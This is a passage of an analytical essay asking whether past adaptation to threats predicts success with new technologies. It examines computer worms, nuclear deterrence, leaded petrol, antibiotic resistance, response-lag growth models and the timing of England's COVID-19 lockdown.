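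Updated machines fared far better. In a test reported by Wehner of the *Denver Post*, the security firm StillSecure connected six computers to the internet for a week without antivirus software. The one running XP Service Pack 1 received 4,857 attacks, and Blaster and Sasser infected it within 18 minutes. The one running Service Pack 2 received 16 attacks and survived them all. *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming* (Naraine, 2005) reports a similar pattern in Microsoft's records of Blaster removals: 79 percent were from the original version of XP, 21 percent from Service Pack 1, and almost none from Service Pack 2. Service Pack 2 both closed the flaw and turned on the firewall, so these records cannot show which of the two did more.

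The change of motive that Maiffret describes may well explain why fewer people wrote new worms like Blaster. It cannot explain why Blaster itself stopped infecting updated computers, because a worm already released keeps scanning for targets even if its author's motives change. Botnets like those that sent spam were worth more if the owners of the hijacked computers didn't notice. Conficker fits this pattern. It began spreading in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a patch, and assembled millions of infected Windows machines into a botnet that did surprisingly little visible damage.

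Better defences therefore probably account for most of the decline in fast, automatic infection, while the profit motive made the remaining attacks harder to notice. Some of the harm also shifted to spyware, malicious email and identity theft, all of which were causing trouble in 2005. The firewall did little to protect users who had been tricked into installing malicious software.

### Did bug bounties, automated testing and patching do it?

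In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite worms as evidence that society can handle new digital threats without restricting access to the technology. They credit bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws), better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching. Some of these match the timing of the worms' decline much better than others.

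Bug bounties are the weakest explanation for the worms' decline. According to Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), the company paid its first rewards to outside researchers in 2011, seven years after Sasser. Netscape had offered a bounty for its browser in 1995, and the security firm iDefense began buying reports of flaws in other companies' products in 2002. But bounties pay people to find flaws, and finding them was not what held defenders back. Researchers had reported the flaws behind Code Red and Blaster without any payment from Microsoft, and patches were ready before the worms appeared.

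Automated testing came early enough to help, but it probably wasn't the main reason the crisis ended. After the worms of 2001, Microsoft began developing tools to search its code for security flaws, and it made them a formal part of software development in January 2004. Such tools mainly improve unreleased software, while the worms spread through software that millions of people had already installed. In the year after Sasser, Microsoft still issued 32 "critical" bulletins for flaws that an attacker could exploit without any action by the user.

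The case for patching is much stronger. Microsoft moved to a monthly patch schedule in October 2003, and automatic updates spread widely with Service Pack 2 in 2004, just before the long quiet period. The case for the firewall, which falls under Kapoor and Narayanan's heading of better operating systems, is equally strong because it protected people who had not installed a patch. Kapoor and Narayanan are right that nobody had to restrict access to computers, but they concede that attackers gained a large advantage for a time and that government action might plausibly have reduced the harm.

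### WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017 two worms showed how much still depended on patching. On 14 March Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows file sharing. A month later a group called the Shadow Brokers published a US National Security Agency tool for exploiting the flaw. The first worm, WannaCry, used that tool on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It encrypted files, demanded a ransom, and reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Estimates of the total cost ran as high as $4 billion. In England it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts, and the health department later estimated that it cost the National Health Service £92 million.

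WannaCry could have done much more damage. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found an unregistered web address in its code and registered it to track the infections. He did not know that the worm was programmed to stop if that address responded. Registering it halted most of the spread on the first day, before many American offices had been exposed.

NotPetya struck on 27 June, 105 days after the same patch. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military hackers, planted it in an update for Ukrainian accounting software. It exploited the file-sharing flaw, but it also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched machine could expose a whole network of patched ones. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion.

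The defences of 2004 had gaps that these worms could use. Offices routinely allow file sharing between their own computers, so the firewalls on those computers let the worms through. NotPetya also arrived through a software update, a channel that companies had taught their customers to trust. Hospitals and manufacturers often delay patches because an update may break specialised equipment or interrupt work, and for many of them the 59 days between the patch's release and WannaCry were not enough.

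### Damage that people could repair

The response to the early worms succeeded by the test of reducing harm to a tolerated level before it became irreparable, though luck helped. Rebooting a computer removed Code Red, although the worm could return if the owner had not installed the patch. Slammer only clogged networks and databases, and Moore and colleagues warned that it would probably have done far more harm with a destructive payload. Experts told GAO in 1989 that a slightly different Morris worm could have erased files, or altered them unnoticed for weeks. The industry saw several costly demonstrations of what a worm could do, and most victims got their computers back afterwards.

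Recovery was harder after NotPetya. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. It rebuilt its network's central directory from the one remaining copy, in Ghana, which had survived only because a power cut took it offline.

Protection against even the older worms reached people unevenly. In late 2005 Microsoft was still removing about 500 copies of Blaster a day, and one of its managers thought many were reinfections of computers whose owners had reinstalled Windows from the original disc, without the patch. Eugene Spafford, who analysed the Morris worm in 1988, argues in CERIAS's *Reflecting on the Internet Worm at 35* (2023) that organisations still neglect several of its lessons. They hide break-ins from one another, give programs more access than they need, and write software in languages prone to buffer overflows. He adds that fewer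 kinds of operating system are in use now than in 1988, so one attack can more easily work on a large share of the world's computers.

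## Where did adaptation fail or come too late?

Spam filters and software patches improved because defenders could fail many times, learn from each failure and still recover most of what users had lost. That process failed for the atomic bomb, leaded petrol and antibiotic resistance, although each time well-informed people expected familiar methods to be enough.

### The atomic bomb and the missing defence

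Within months of Hiroshima, American leaders found reassurance in military history. In October 1945 Admiral Chester Nimitz told an audience at the Washington Monument that people had so far been able to devise a defence against every weapon. President Truman told Congress the same month that "every new weapon will eventually bring some counter-defense against it". In November Scientific American reported that General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected this to be true even of the atomic bomb. Canada's General Andrew McNaughton thought the means of countering it were already "clearly in sight".

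People who argued that we had adapted before had some good examples. Iron armour had countered the naval shell gun, depth charges had countered the submarine, and fighters and anti-aircraft guns had countered the bomber. Bernard Brodie, a naval strategist at Yale, went through the same examples in *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) and replied that few of these defences had been complete. After the First World War the British thought that sonar and depth charges had beaten the submarine, yet slightly improved U-boats later sank millions of tons of shipping. People had got used to calling a defence satisfactory if it merely reduced the damage.

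A partial defence had been good enough for London in 1944. On the best day of the campaign against the V-1 flying bomb, the defenders shot down 97 of the 101 that approached England, and four reached the city. Brodie pointed out that if those four had carried atomic bombs, the survivors would not have considered the record a good one. If each missile has the same independent chance of being stopped, a defence that stops 96 percent of them has less than a 2 percent chance of stopping all 101. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, it would need about a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one.

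Brodie then took up the other grounds for comfort:

- **Ordinary bombing could do the same damage.** Some air force officers said that two days of routine raids could have destroyed Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but the 500 or more bombers needed for those raids could destroy 500 cities if each carried an atomic bomb.
- **Air superiority would keep the bombers out.** Off Okinawa the outnumbered Japanese lost over 4,000 aircraft in two months, and still sank or damaged 253 American warships. An attacker with atomic bombs could accept losses on that scale.
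- **The bombs cost too much to risk.** Arnold argued that nearly every one would have to reach its target. If the first $2 billion had produced 20 bombs, each had cost as much as a battleship, but the physicist Robert Oppenheimer expected the price to fall to about $1 million, less than that of two heavy bombers.
- **Distance protected America.** A bomber that did not have to return could fly several times as far. In November 1945 one flew non-stop from Guam to Washington, about 8,200 miles.
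- **The side with more bombs would be safe.** If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a country's economy, having 6,000 would add little security against an enemy with 2,000.
- **Uranium was scarce, and the design was secret.** Brodie thought there was enough ore to destroy every large city, and that other countries would be producing bombs within five to ten years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, called that a problem for "our grandchildren". The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

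He worried less than some scientists about saboteurs smuggling bombs into cities in trunks, because the devices were heavy and complicated, and the discovery of one would reveal the plan.

Brodie's main argument was that earlier adaptation had worked because new weapons were at first limited enough in their use or effects "to permit some timely measure of adaptation". Armies first faced only a few of them, survived, and adjusted. The atomic bomb was several million times as powerful, pound for pound, as any earlier explosive, so he concluded that past experience of eventual adjustment "might just as well be thrown out the window".

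Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie at the Beginning* (2014) argues that nobody was more prescient about the nuclear future than Bernard Brodie, though he got some predictions wrong. For example, he underestimated the danger by doubting that the bomb's power would ever increase enormously. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about 700 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has been right so far about defence. No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, although the United States has built interceptors meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea.

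### Deterrence, treaties and luck

Since nothing could protect a city under attack, Brodie looked for ways to prevent the attack. In the book's next chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946), he argued that an aggressor who expected retaliation would gain nothing by striking first, since even the winner would suffer more destruction than any defeated nation in history. A good chance of retaliation, or even the belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack. The first task was therefore to make sure that a country could still strike back after being attacked. The American military had existed mainly to win wars, he wrote, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He also saw the weak point, that irresponsible or desperate men might again come to rule powerful states.

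Deterrence is a way of adapting to nuclear weapons without limiting the weapons themselves. Brodie wrote in a later essay, *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, that it was still the dominant concept of nuclear strategy. Governments also agreed to limits on the weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed most countries to not having them, and a series of American-Soviet agreements capped and later cut the largest arsenals. The last of those agreements, New START, expired in February 2026.

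Luck also played a part in avoiding nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was stifling. According to one officer on board, the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready, until Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him down. Other crew members dispute how far the preparations went, but the incident could have led to nuclear war even if no one in Washington or Moscow wanted one.

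On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system showed five missiles approaching from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors, reasoning that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He later said that he had not been sure. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Petrov could not have ordered a counter-attack himself, so reporting a real attack would not necessarily have led to war, but it would have left Soviet leaders a few minutes to judge the warning at one of the tensest points of the Cold War.

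Many scholars nevertheless regard the years since 1945 as a success for adaptation. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called the absence of war between the great powers "the long peace", and the economist Thomas Schelling, in his 2005 Nobel lecture, gave much of the credit to a taboo against using nuclear weapons that grew stronger with each decade. Considerable evidence supports this view. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union failed in Afghanistan, but neither used nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Leaders also learned from close calls such as the Cuban missile crisis, when messages took hours to arrive, and Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963.

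It is harder to establish how much of the peace these measures caused. Mueller, who also argues against alarm over AI, has argued since the 1980s that nuclear weapons were largely irrelevant to the peace, because the countries that emerged from the Second World War did not want to fight another. If he is right, the long peace is poor evidence for deterrence. And if B-59 and the 1983 alarm were as dangerous as they appear, the peace also depended partly on luck. The measures probably made nuclear war less likely, but such a war would still do more harm than a society could tolerate, and the measures have to keep working every year. People have managed the danger so far, but with some luck and only after the loss of life in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This makes the bomb a weaker precedent for adaptation than spam or the early worms.

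### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

Unlike nuclear weapons, which frightened people from the first day, lead in petrol did its damage slowly enough for its makers to dispute the harm for decades. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from "knocking", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that when the US Surgeon General asked about the risk to the public, the company's chemist Thomas Midgley answered that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had collected any experimental data.

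In the autumn of 1924, five workers died within about a week at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the gasoline additive tetraethyl lead. The first began hallucinating and had to be restrained. The manufacturers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for the 20th of that month.

Robert Kehoe, a physician who advised the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, made the case for relying on existing methods. He said that factory workers were in danger, but that discipline and careful handling could eliminate the hazard. He also said the company would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone showed that it endangered the public, but that so useful a product should not be given up on the basis of opinion. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, describes why this sounded reasonable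 and worked so well for the industry. The company would have been right to sell the fuel if it turned out to be harmless, but if it was harmful, proof would take a long time and the public would bear the damage in the meantime.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that leaded petrol would be in almost universal use before the public or the government noticed. Other public health experts wanted the fuel off the market until somebody had shown it to be safe. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, thought that 27 months of sales should already have revealed any poisoning, and declared the fuel safe.

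In 1925, critics of Kehoe's side had little direct evidence of harm to the public, while the benefits to motorists were obvious. But there was an alternative to lead. In 1921 Midgley himself had driven from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol containing 30 percent alcohol, and told fellow engineers that it burned cleanly and did not knock. Its main drawback was the price. Once the company had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any alternative existed.

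A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, but warned that wider use over a longer period might prove more dangerous, and urged that research continue. An incrementalist would recommend something close to this, but it depended on independent monitoring, which did not happen. The Public Health Service did not pay for further studies, and for about 40 years the industry funded almost all of the research, much of it in Kehoe's laboratory. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission even forbade competitors to criticise Ethyl's petrol as dangerous.

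Kehoe found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican villagers who lived far from any industry. He concluded that a certain amount of lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth from lead in minerals, found that lead from outside kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that the amounts Kehoe called normal were typical but not natural. By his estimate, Americans carried at least 100 times as much lead as people naturally would, and city air contained about 2,000 times as much as it had before industrialization. Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people, which hides much of the harm, and there was no longer a truly unexposed living population to use instead.

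Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson soon lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Evidence that everyday levels of lead harm children took longer to emerge. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* dates the first convincing evidence of lower IQ to 1979, when Herbert Needleman published a study of lead in children's milk teeth. In 1966 Kehoe had told the Senate that he knew of no lead poisoning in young children with less than about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, whereas American health authorities now act at 3.5.

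Leaded petrol ended only partly because of concern for children. General Motors had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that new cars would have catalytic converters to meet clean-air rules. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company now needed unleaded fuel. The US Environmental Protection Agency also ordered a gradual reduction in lead to protect health. Makers of lead additives sued and won at first, but in 1976 an appeal court held that the law allowed the agency to act before harm had occurred, which reversed Kehoe's rule after half a century. Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average level in people's blood fell by 37 percent.

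Other countries took much longer. In 2002, 117 of them still used leaded petrol, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP and its partners helped governments test people's blood, overcome resistance from fuel dealers and upgrade refineries. Leaded fuel for cars ended worldwide when Algeria stopped selling it in July 2021, a response lag of 97 years from the first workers' deaths. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* examines light aircraft, which remain a source of lead.

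By then vehicles had released more than nine million tonnes of lead, according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025). The paper concludes that at least half of the world's people in the 1970s and 1980s had blood lead levels that would prompt action today. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost about 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of two to three points each. The loss per person is small but largely permanent, and later cuts in emissions cannot reverse it. Lead also stays in the soil and returns to the air as dust. Chen and colleagues attribute 30 to 40 percent of the lead now in London's air to petrol burned long ago.

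Deaths are harder to count. Estimates of deaths in 2019 from all sources of lead, including paint and batteries, range from 850,000 to 5.5 million. WYSO (2023) reported that the lower figure covers only deaths through high blood pressure, while the higher one also includes other damage to the heart and arteries. The Center for Global Development's *Does Lead Exposure Really Kill Five Million People Per Year?* concludes that the higher figure is probably right, though it finds weaker causal evidence for heart disease than for harm to children's cognition. UNEP cites an estimate that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Even if that figure is far too high, the ban clearly worked, but it came decades too late for several generations of children.

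### Antibiotic resistance and a remedy that wears out

Doctors had antibiotics to treat bacterial infections, and they knew from the start that the drugs could stop working. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too weak to kill bacteria could make them resistant. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply without competition. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, even across species. Each use of the drug therefore makes it slightly less useful for later patients, even when the dose is correct and the patient benefits.

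Antibiotic resistance developed quickly. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* samples resistant to penicillin rose from 14 percent in 1946 to 59 percent in 1948. Around 1960, British doctors began using methicillin, which was designed to work against such strains, and in 1961 they reported the first strains that were also resistant to methicillin.

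Optimism was reasonable at the time because new drugs kept arriving. In 1962 the Australian Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet wrote that the middle of the century had seen the virtual elimination of infectious disease as a significant factor in social life. (A better-known remark attributed to a US Surgeon General, that it was time to close the book on infectious diseases, appears to be a legend.) The usual method was to replace each drug as it failed, which worked as long as chemists kept finding new classes, meaning families of drugs that attack bacteria in a new way or have a new basic structure.

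| Decade | Main antibiotic classes entering medical use |
|---|---|
| 1930s | Sulphonamides |
| 1940s | Penicillins, aminoglycosides, tetracyclines, chloramphenicol |
| 1950s | Macrolides, glycopeptides, polymyxins |
| 1960s | Quinolones, cephalosporins, rifamycins, lincosamides |
| 1970s | Fosfomycin |
| 1980s | Carbapenems, monobactams |
| 1990s | No major new class |
| 2000s | Oxazolidinones, lipopeptides |
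| 2010s | A few drugs for narrow uses, such as bedaquiline for tuberculosis |
| 2020s | Gepotidacin, approved in the United States in 2025 for urinary infections |

The table makes the later decades look somewhat better than they were. Carbapenems and monobactams are chemical relatives of penicillin, and researchers had discovered the two classes of the 2000s by the late 1980s. Researchers had found the easiest antibiotics first, mostly substances made by soil microbes. Money also became a problem. Doctors sensibly keep a new antibiotic in reserve so that it stays effective, so its maker sells very little of it, and most patients need it for only a week or two. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the next year. In October 2025 the World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial medicines in clinical trials, down from 97 two years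 earlier, and considered only 15 of them innovative.

Careless use made bacteria resistant to existing antibiotics sooner. Colistin, an old antibiotic with harsh side effects, became a last resort for infections that nothing else could treat, while Chinese farmers were feeding it to pigs to make them grow faster. In 2015 researchers in China reported a gene for colistin resistance that bacteria could pass to one another, and found it in pigs, meat and hospital patients. China then banned colistin as a growth promoter, but scientists were already finding the gene in many other countries.

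*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, published in *The Lancet* in September 2024 by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, is the most thorough estimate of how many people antimicrobial resistance kills. It estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, meaning those people would have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. Another 3.57 million people died with a resistant infection that might have killed them anyway. Direct deaths exceeded a million every year from 1990 to 2021, for a total of more than 30 million. If current trends continue, the paper projects 39 million more between 2025 and 2050, with the yearly figure reaching 1.91 million. These numbers come from models, and many of the poorest countries have few laboratories to supply data for them.

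The World Health Organization reported in October 2025 that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to standard treatment, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in over 40 percent of the drug-microbe combinations it tracks. The one-in-six figure may be too high, because hospitals with little capacity tend to test only their sickest patients.

Some adaptation has worked. The *Lancet* study found that deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, mainly because vaccines and cleaner water prevented infections, but deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80 percent. England more than halved its bloodstream infections with methicillin-resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* within a few years of setting hospitals a target in 2004, largely through better hygiene. Since 2022 it has also paid some manufacturers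 a fixed annual fee regardless of how much of the drug doctors use, so those companies don't lose revenue when the drug is held in reserve. The *Lancet* study estimates that better care for infections and wider access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths by 2050, but the response has not yet reduced total deaths.

### Where the adaptation cycle broke

People recognised the danger of the atomic bomb immediately, but the cycle of adaptation broke down when they looked for a response. No defence could protect a city, so governments turned to preventing attacks through deterrence, which they cannot safely test by letting it fail.

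With leaded petrol, the cycle failed at its first step, identifying and assessing the risk. Experts warned of the danger, but the people with the money to measure it had an incentive not to find it, and lead soon became so widespread that the damage looked normal. The last step, checking the result of the 1926 decision, failed for the same reasons. Better responses, including alcohol blends and removing the lead, were available throughout.

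With antibiotics, adaptation began to fail at the third step, putting the response into practice, because using the drugs gradually made them less effective. This would have been manageable if new drugs had arrived fast enough to replace the ones that failed. But the cycle slowed from the 1970s, as new classes of antibiotics became harder to find and companies lost the incentive to look for them.

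## How fast can a threat grow before the response falls behind?

A society can also fail when every step of the adaptation cycle works but the threat grows faster than people can complete the cycle. Two small models make this more precise. They use invented round numbers to show how the quantities depend on one another, and they aren't forecasts.

### Growth during the lag

Suppose that a harm doubles every $T$ days and that the response lag is $L$ days. By the time a working response is in place, the harm has grown by a factor of

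$$2^{L/T}$$

If the harm doubles every 3 days and the response lags by 14 days, the harm grows by a factor of $2^{14/3}$, or about 25, before the response takes effect. Acting a week earlier reduces that factor to $2^{7/3}$, or about 5, so the harm is one-fifth as large. The growth factor depends only on the ratio of the lag to the doubling time. A threat that doubled once a year would grow by only about 3% during a 14-day lag. The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, which was too fast for any human response.

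The formula also explains why a timely response tends to look premature. Suppose a society can tolerate 1,000 new cases of an illness a day. With the same lag and doubling time, it has to act when there are about 40 a day. At that point, a sceptic can truthfully say the problem is small and society has coped with worse.

Extra capacity gives responders little additional time against this kind of growth. During the first wave of COVID-19, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Challenges in control of Covid-19* that doubling local hospital capacity, an immense effort, would delay running out of beds by only three days.

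### A moving target

Other threats advance steadily, as when criminals keep inventing new frauds. Let $G$ be the gap between the threat and the defences, $v$ the speed at which the threat advances, and $k$ the share of the gap that defenders close per unit of time. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = v - kG, \qquad G(t) = \frac{v}{k} + \left(G_0 - \frac{v}{k}\right)e^{-kt}$$

where $G_0$ is the gap at the start. Wherever it starts, the gap settles at $v/k$, the size at which defenders close it as fast as the threat opens it. If society can tolerate a gap of at most $G_{\max}$, adaptation fails once $v/k$ exceeds $G_{\max}$. The critical rate of change is therefore $k \times G_{\max}$.

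A hypothetical bank can bear the losses from 30 open frauds, meaning working tricks that its staff have not yet blocked. Criminals find 10 new ones a month. The fraud team blocks open frauds at a rate of $k = 0.5$ a month, so each stays open for two months on average. The gap settles at 10/0.5, or 20 open frauds, which the bank can bear even though it never blocks them all.

Now the criminals get better tools and find 20 new frauds a month, while the team works as before. The gap grows toward 40 and passes 30 after about six weeks. The critical speed was 15 new frauds a month. To cope with 20, the team would have to raise $k$ to about 0.67. The bank could easily miss the problem in its records, because the team would end up blocking twice as many frauds a month as before, which looks like successful adaptation.

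Biologists use much the same model for species in a changing environment. In 1993 Michael Lynch and Russell Lande considered a population in which the best value of a trait, such as body size or flowering date, keeps shifting as the climate changes. The population evolves toward that value but lags behind it, by an amount that depends on how fast the environment changes, how strong natural selection is and how much genetic variation the population has. Selection and variation together correspond to $k$. As *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics* (2016) explains, extinction comes much sooner once the change exceeds a critical rate, because the population then lags so far behind that its members no longer replace themselves. The species may still seem to be keeping up, because it can evolve steadily the whole time.

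*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a related idea from climate research called "rate-dependent tipping", in which a system moves abruptly away from its usual state because conditions changed too quickly. This can happen without a random shock, even if the new conditions are not dangerous in themselves. *Statistical physics approaches to the complex Earth system* (2020) describes it as a failure to track a moving state. One example is a linear model with a "tipping radius", which corresponds to $G_{\max}$. For the "we've adapted before" argument, this means a society might live comfortably with a technology that arrived over fifty years but be overwhelmed if the same technology arrived in five.

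### When the threat itself accelerates

Suppose next that the threat grows exponentially, so that its level is $S_0e^{rt}$ and it advances at the speed $rS_0e^{rt}$. If defenders still close a share $k$ of the gap, then after a while

$$G(t) \approx \frac{r}{r+k}\,S_0e^{rt}$$

The gap becomes a constant fraction of the threat, so it grows exponentially too. If the threat doubles every year, $r$ is about 0.69 a year. With a $k$ of 6 a year, the same as the bank's 0.5 a month, the gap is about 10 percent of the threat and also doubles every year. Doubling $k$ would cut the gap to about 5.5 percent of the threat, but the threat's growth would bring the gap back to its old size in 11 months. As with the hospital beds, doubling the effort delays the gap's growth by at most one doubling time.

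Stopping a constant fraction of a threat is sometimes good enough. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand lets more through as spam grows, but users hardly notice if their genuine mail grows just as fast. People don't, however, tolerate more deaths just because a threat has grown. So it matters a lot whether a threat advances steadily or exponentially, and the same question arises about AI progress.

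### What happened in early 2020

COVID-19 is a good test case, though not a technology, because researchers measured both how fast it grew and how long responses took. In *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021) estimated that confirmed cases in European countries doubled every 3 days on average before governments restricted contact, with a range of 2.2 to 4.3 days. Most early publications had put the figure at 5 to 7 days. Anyone who planned on a six-day doubling time would have expected cases to grow fivefold in two weeks, whereas a three-day doubling time meant 25-fold growth. Britain's scientific advisers were among those who underestimated the speed, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*.

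The delay came mostly from the disease itself. People took about five days to develop symptoms and usually several more to reach a hospital, where Britain did most of its testing. In nearly every place that Pellis and colleagues examined, at least nine days, or about three doubling times, passed between infection and detection. Even if a measure started working on its first day, officials could not know that until case counts began to reflect it. On 13 March the British government advised people with symptoms to stay at home. Confirmed cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine more days and rose roughly eightfold. In the Chinese province of Hubei, new cases peaked about two weeks after the lockdown began.

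Such a delay makes it dangerous to proceed by small steps. An official who tries a mild measure, waits for the result and then tries a stricter one loses nine days each time. If two measures in a row had no effect, cases would be 64 times as high by the time the official learned that a third was necessary.

England recorded its first Covid-19 death on 5 March 2020 and went into lockdown 18 days later, on 23 March. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, whose group at Imperial College London advised the government, later put the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At that rate, an unchecked epidemic becomes 20 to 29 times larger in 18 days. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson also recalled that the "costs of over-reacting versus under-reacting were never formally assessed", and thought the enormous cost of suppressing the virus may have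 encouraged advisers to wait for more data.

The data they were waiting for came slowly. By 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than earlier estimates, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) notes that laboratories could process over 6,000 tests a day by 20 March, and that a fraction of these would have been enough for a random survey of the population. The first such survey began sampling on 25 April.

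### Would acting a week earlier have saved lives?

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late". It found that a mandatory lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It also found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

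The figure of 23,000 comes from *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, by Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021). They simulated infections in care homes, hospitals and the wider community in each of England's seven health service regions, and adjusted the model until it matched the records of deaths, hospital admissions and tests. They then reran the model with different lockdown dates.

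| Lockdown date | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

A week made less difference here than in the first model, where it made a factor of five difference. Deaths changed about as much as they would if they doubled every five to eight days. Care homes may be part of the reason, since they accounted for over a quarter of deaths, and infections in them kept rising after the lockdown began.

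Another simulation, *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, gives a larger effect. Starting both voluntary distancing and the lockdown one week earlier cut confirmed cases by 74 percent and deaths by about 34,000. Starting them two weeks earlier cut cases by 93 percent. These percentages fit the formula almost exactly, because if one week leaves 26 percent of the cases, two weeks should leave 26 percent of those, or about 7 percent. This is weak support for the formula, since the simulation was also built on the assumption of exponential growth.

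The Inquiry's summary said that modelling had "established" the reduction in deaths. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected that this overstated the certainty of the result. Its *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* adds that, as Ferguson had confirmed, the modelled scenario moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier, so the 23,000 figure does not measure the effect of the lockdown alone. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that the wording was "too definitive", but replied that Hallett's conclusion rested on all the evidence rather than on one model.

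Wood and colleagues' deeper objection is that infections in England were probably falling before the lockdown on 23 March. They worked backwards from daily deaths, using the known spread of times between infection and death, which has a median of about 23 days. A separate survey asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had started, and the answers also put the peak before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues argue that Knock and colleagues' model could hardly have shown such a peak, because it allowed the trend in contact between people to change only at 12 dates tied to government decisions. When two of Wood's team replaced this with a flexible curve and corrected several other values, infections peaked earlier. They also reconstructed infections in nine other European countries, and found that only two lockdowns, in Belgium and Italy, coincided with the turning point.

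If they are right, the lockdown itself did less than the Inquiry supposed, though they accept that lockdowns made infections fall faster. The case for acting earlier is then weaker but still holds. Whether official advice or people's own caution ended the rapid growth in March, the same change a week earlier would have ended it at a much lower level of infection.

UnHerd (2025) published a broader criticism, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3 percent on average. That average covers lockdowns of different strictness and timing, so it is little help in judging how much one week mattered in England when cases were doubling every few days. It is still a good reason not to credit lockdowns with every fall in infections.

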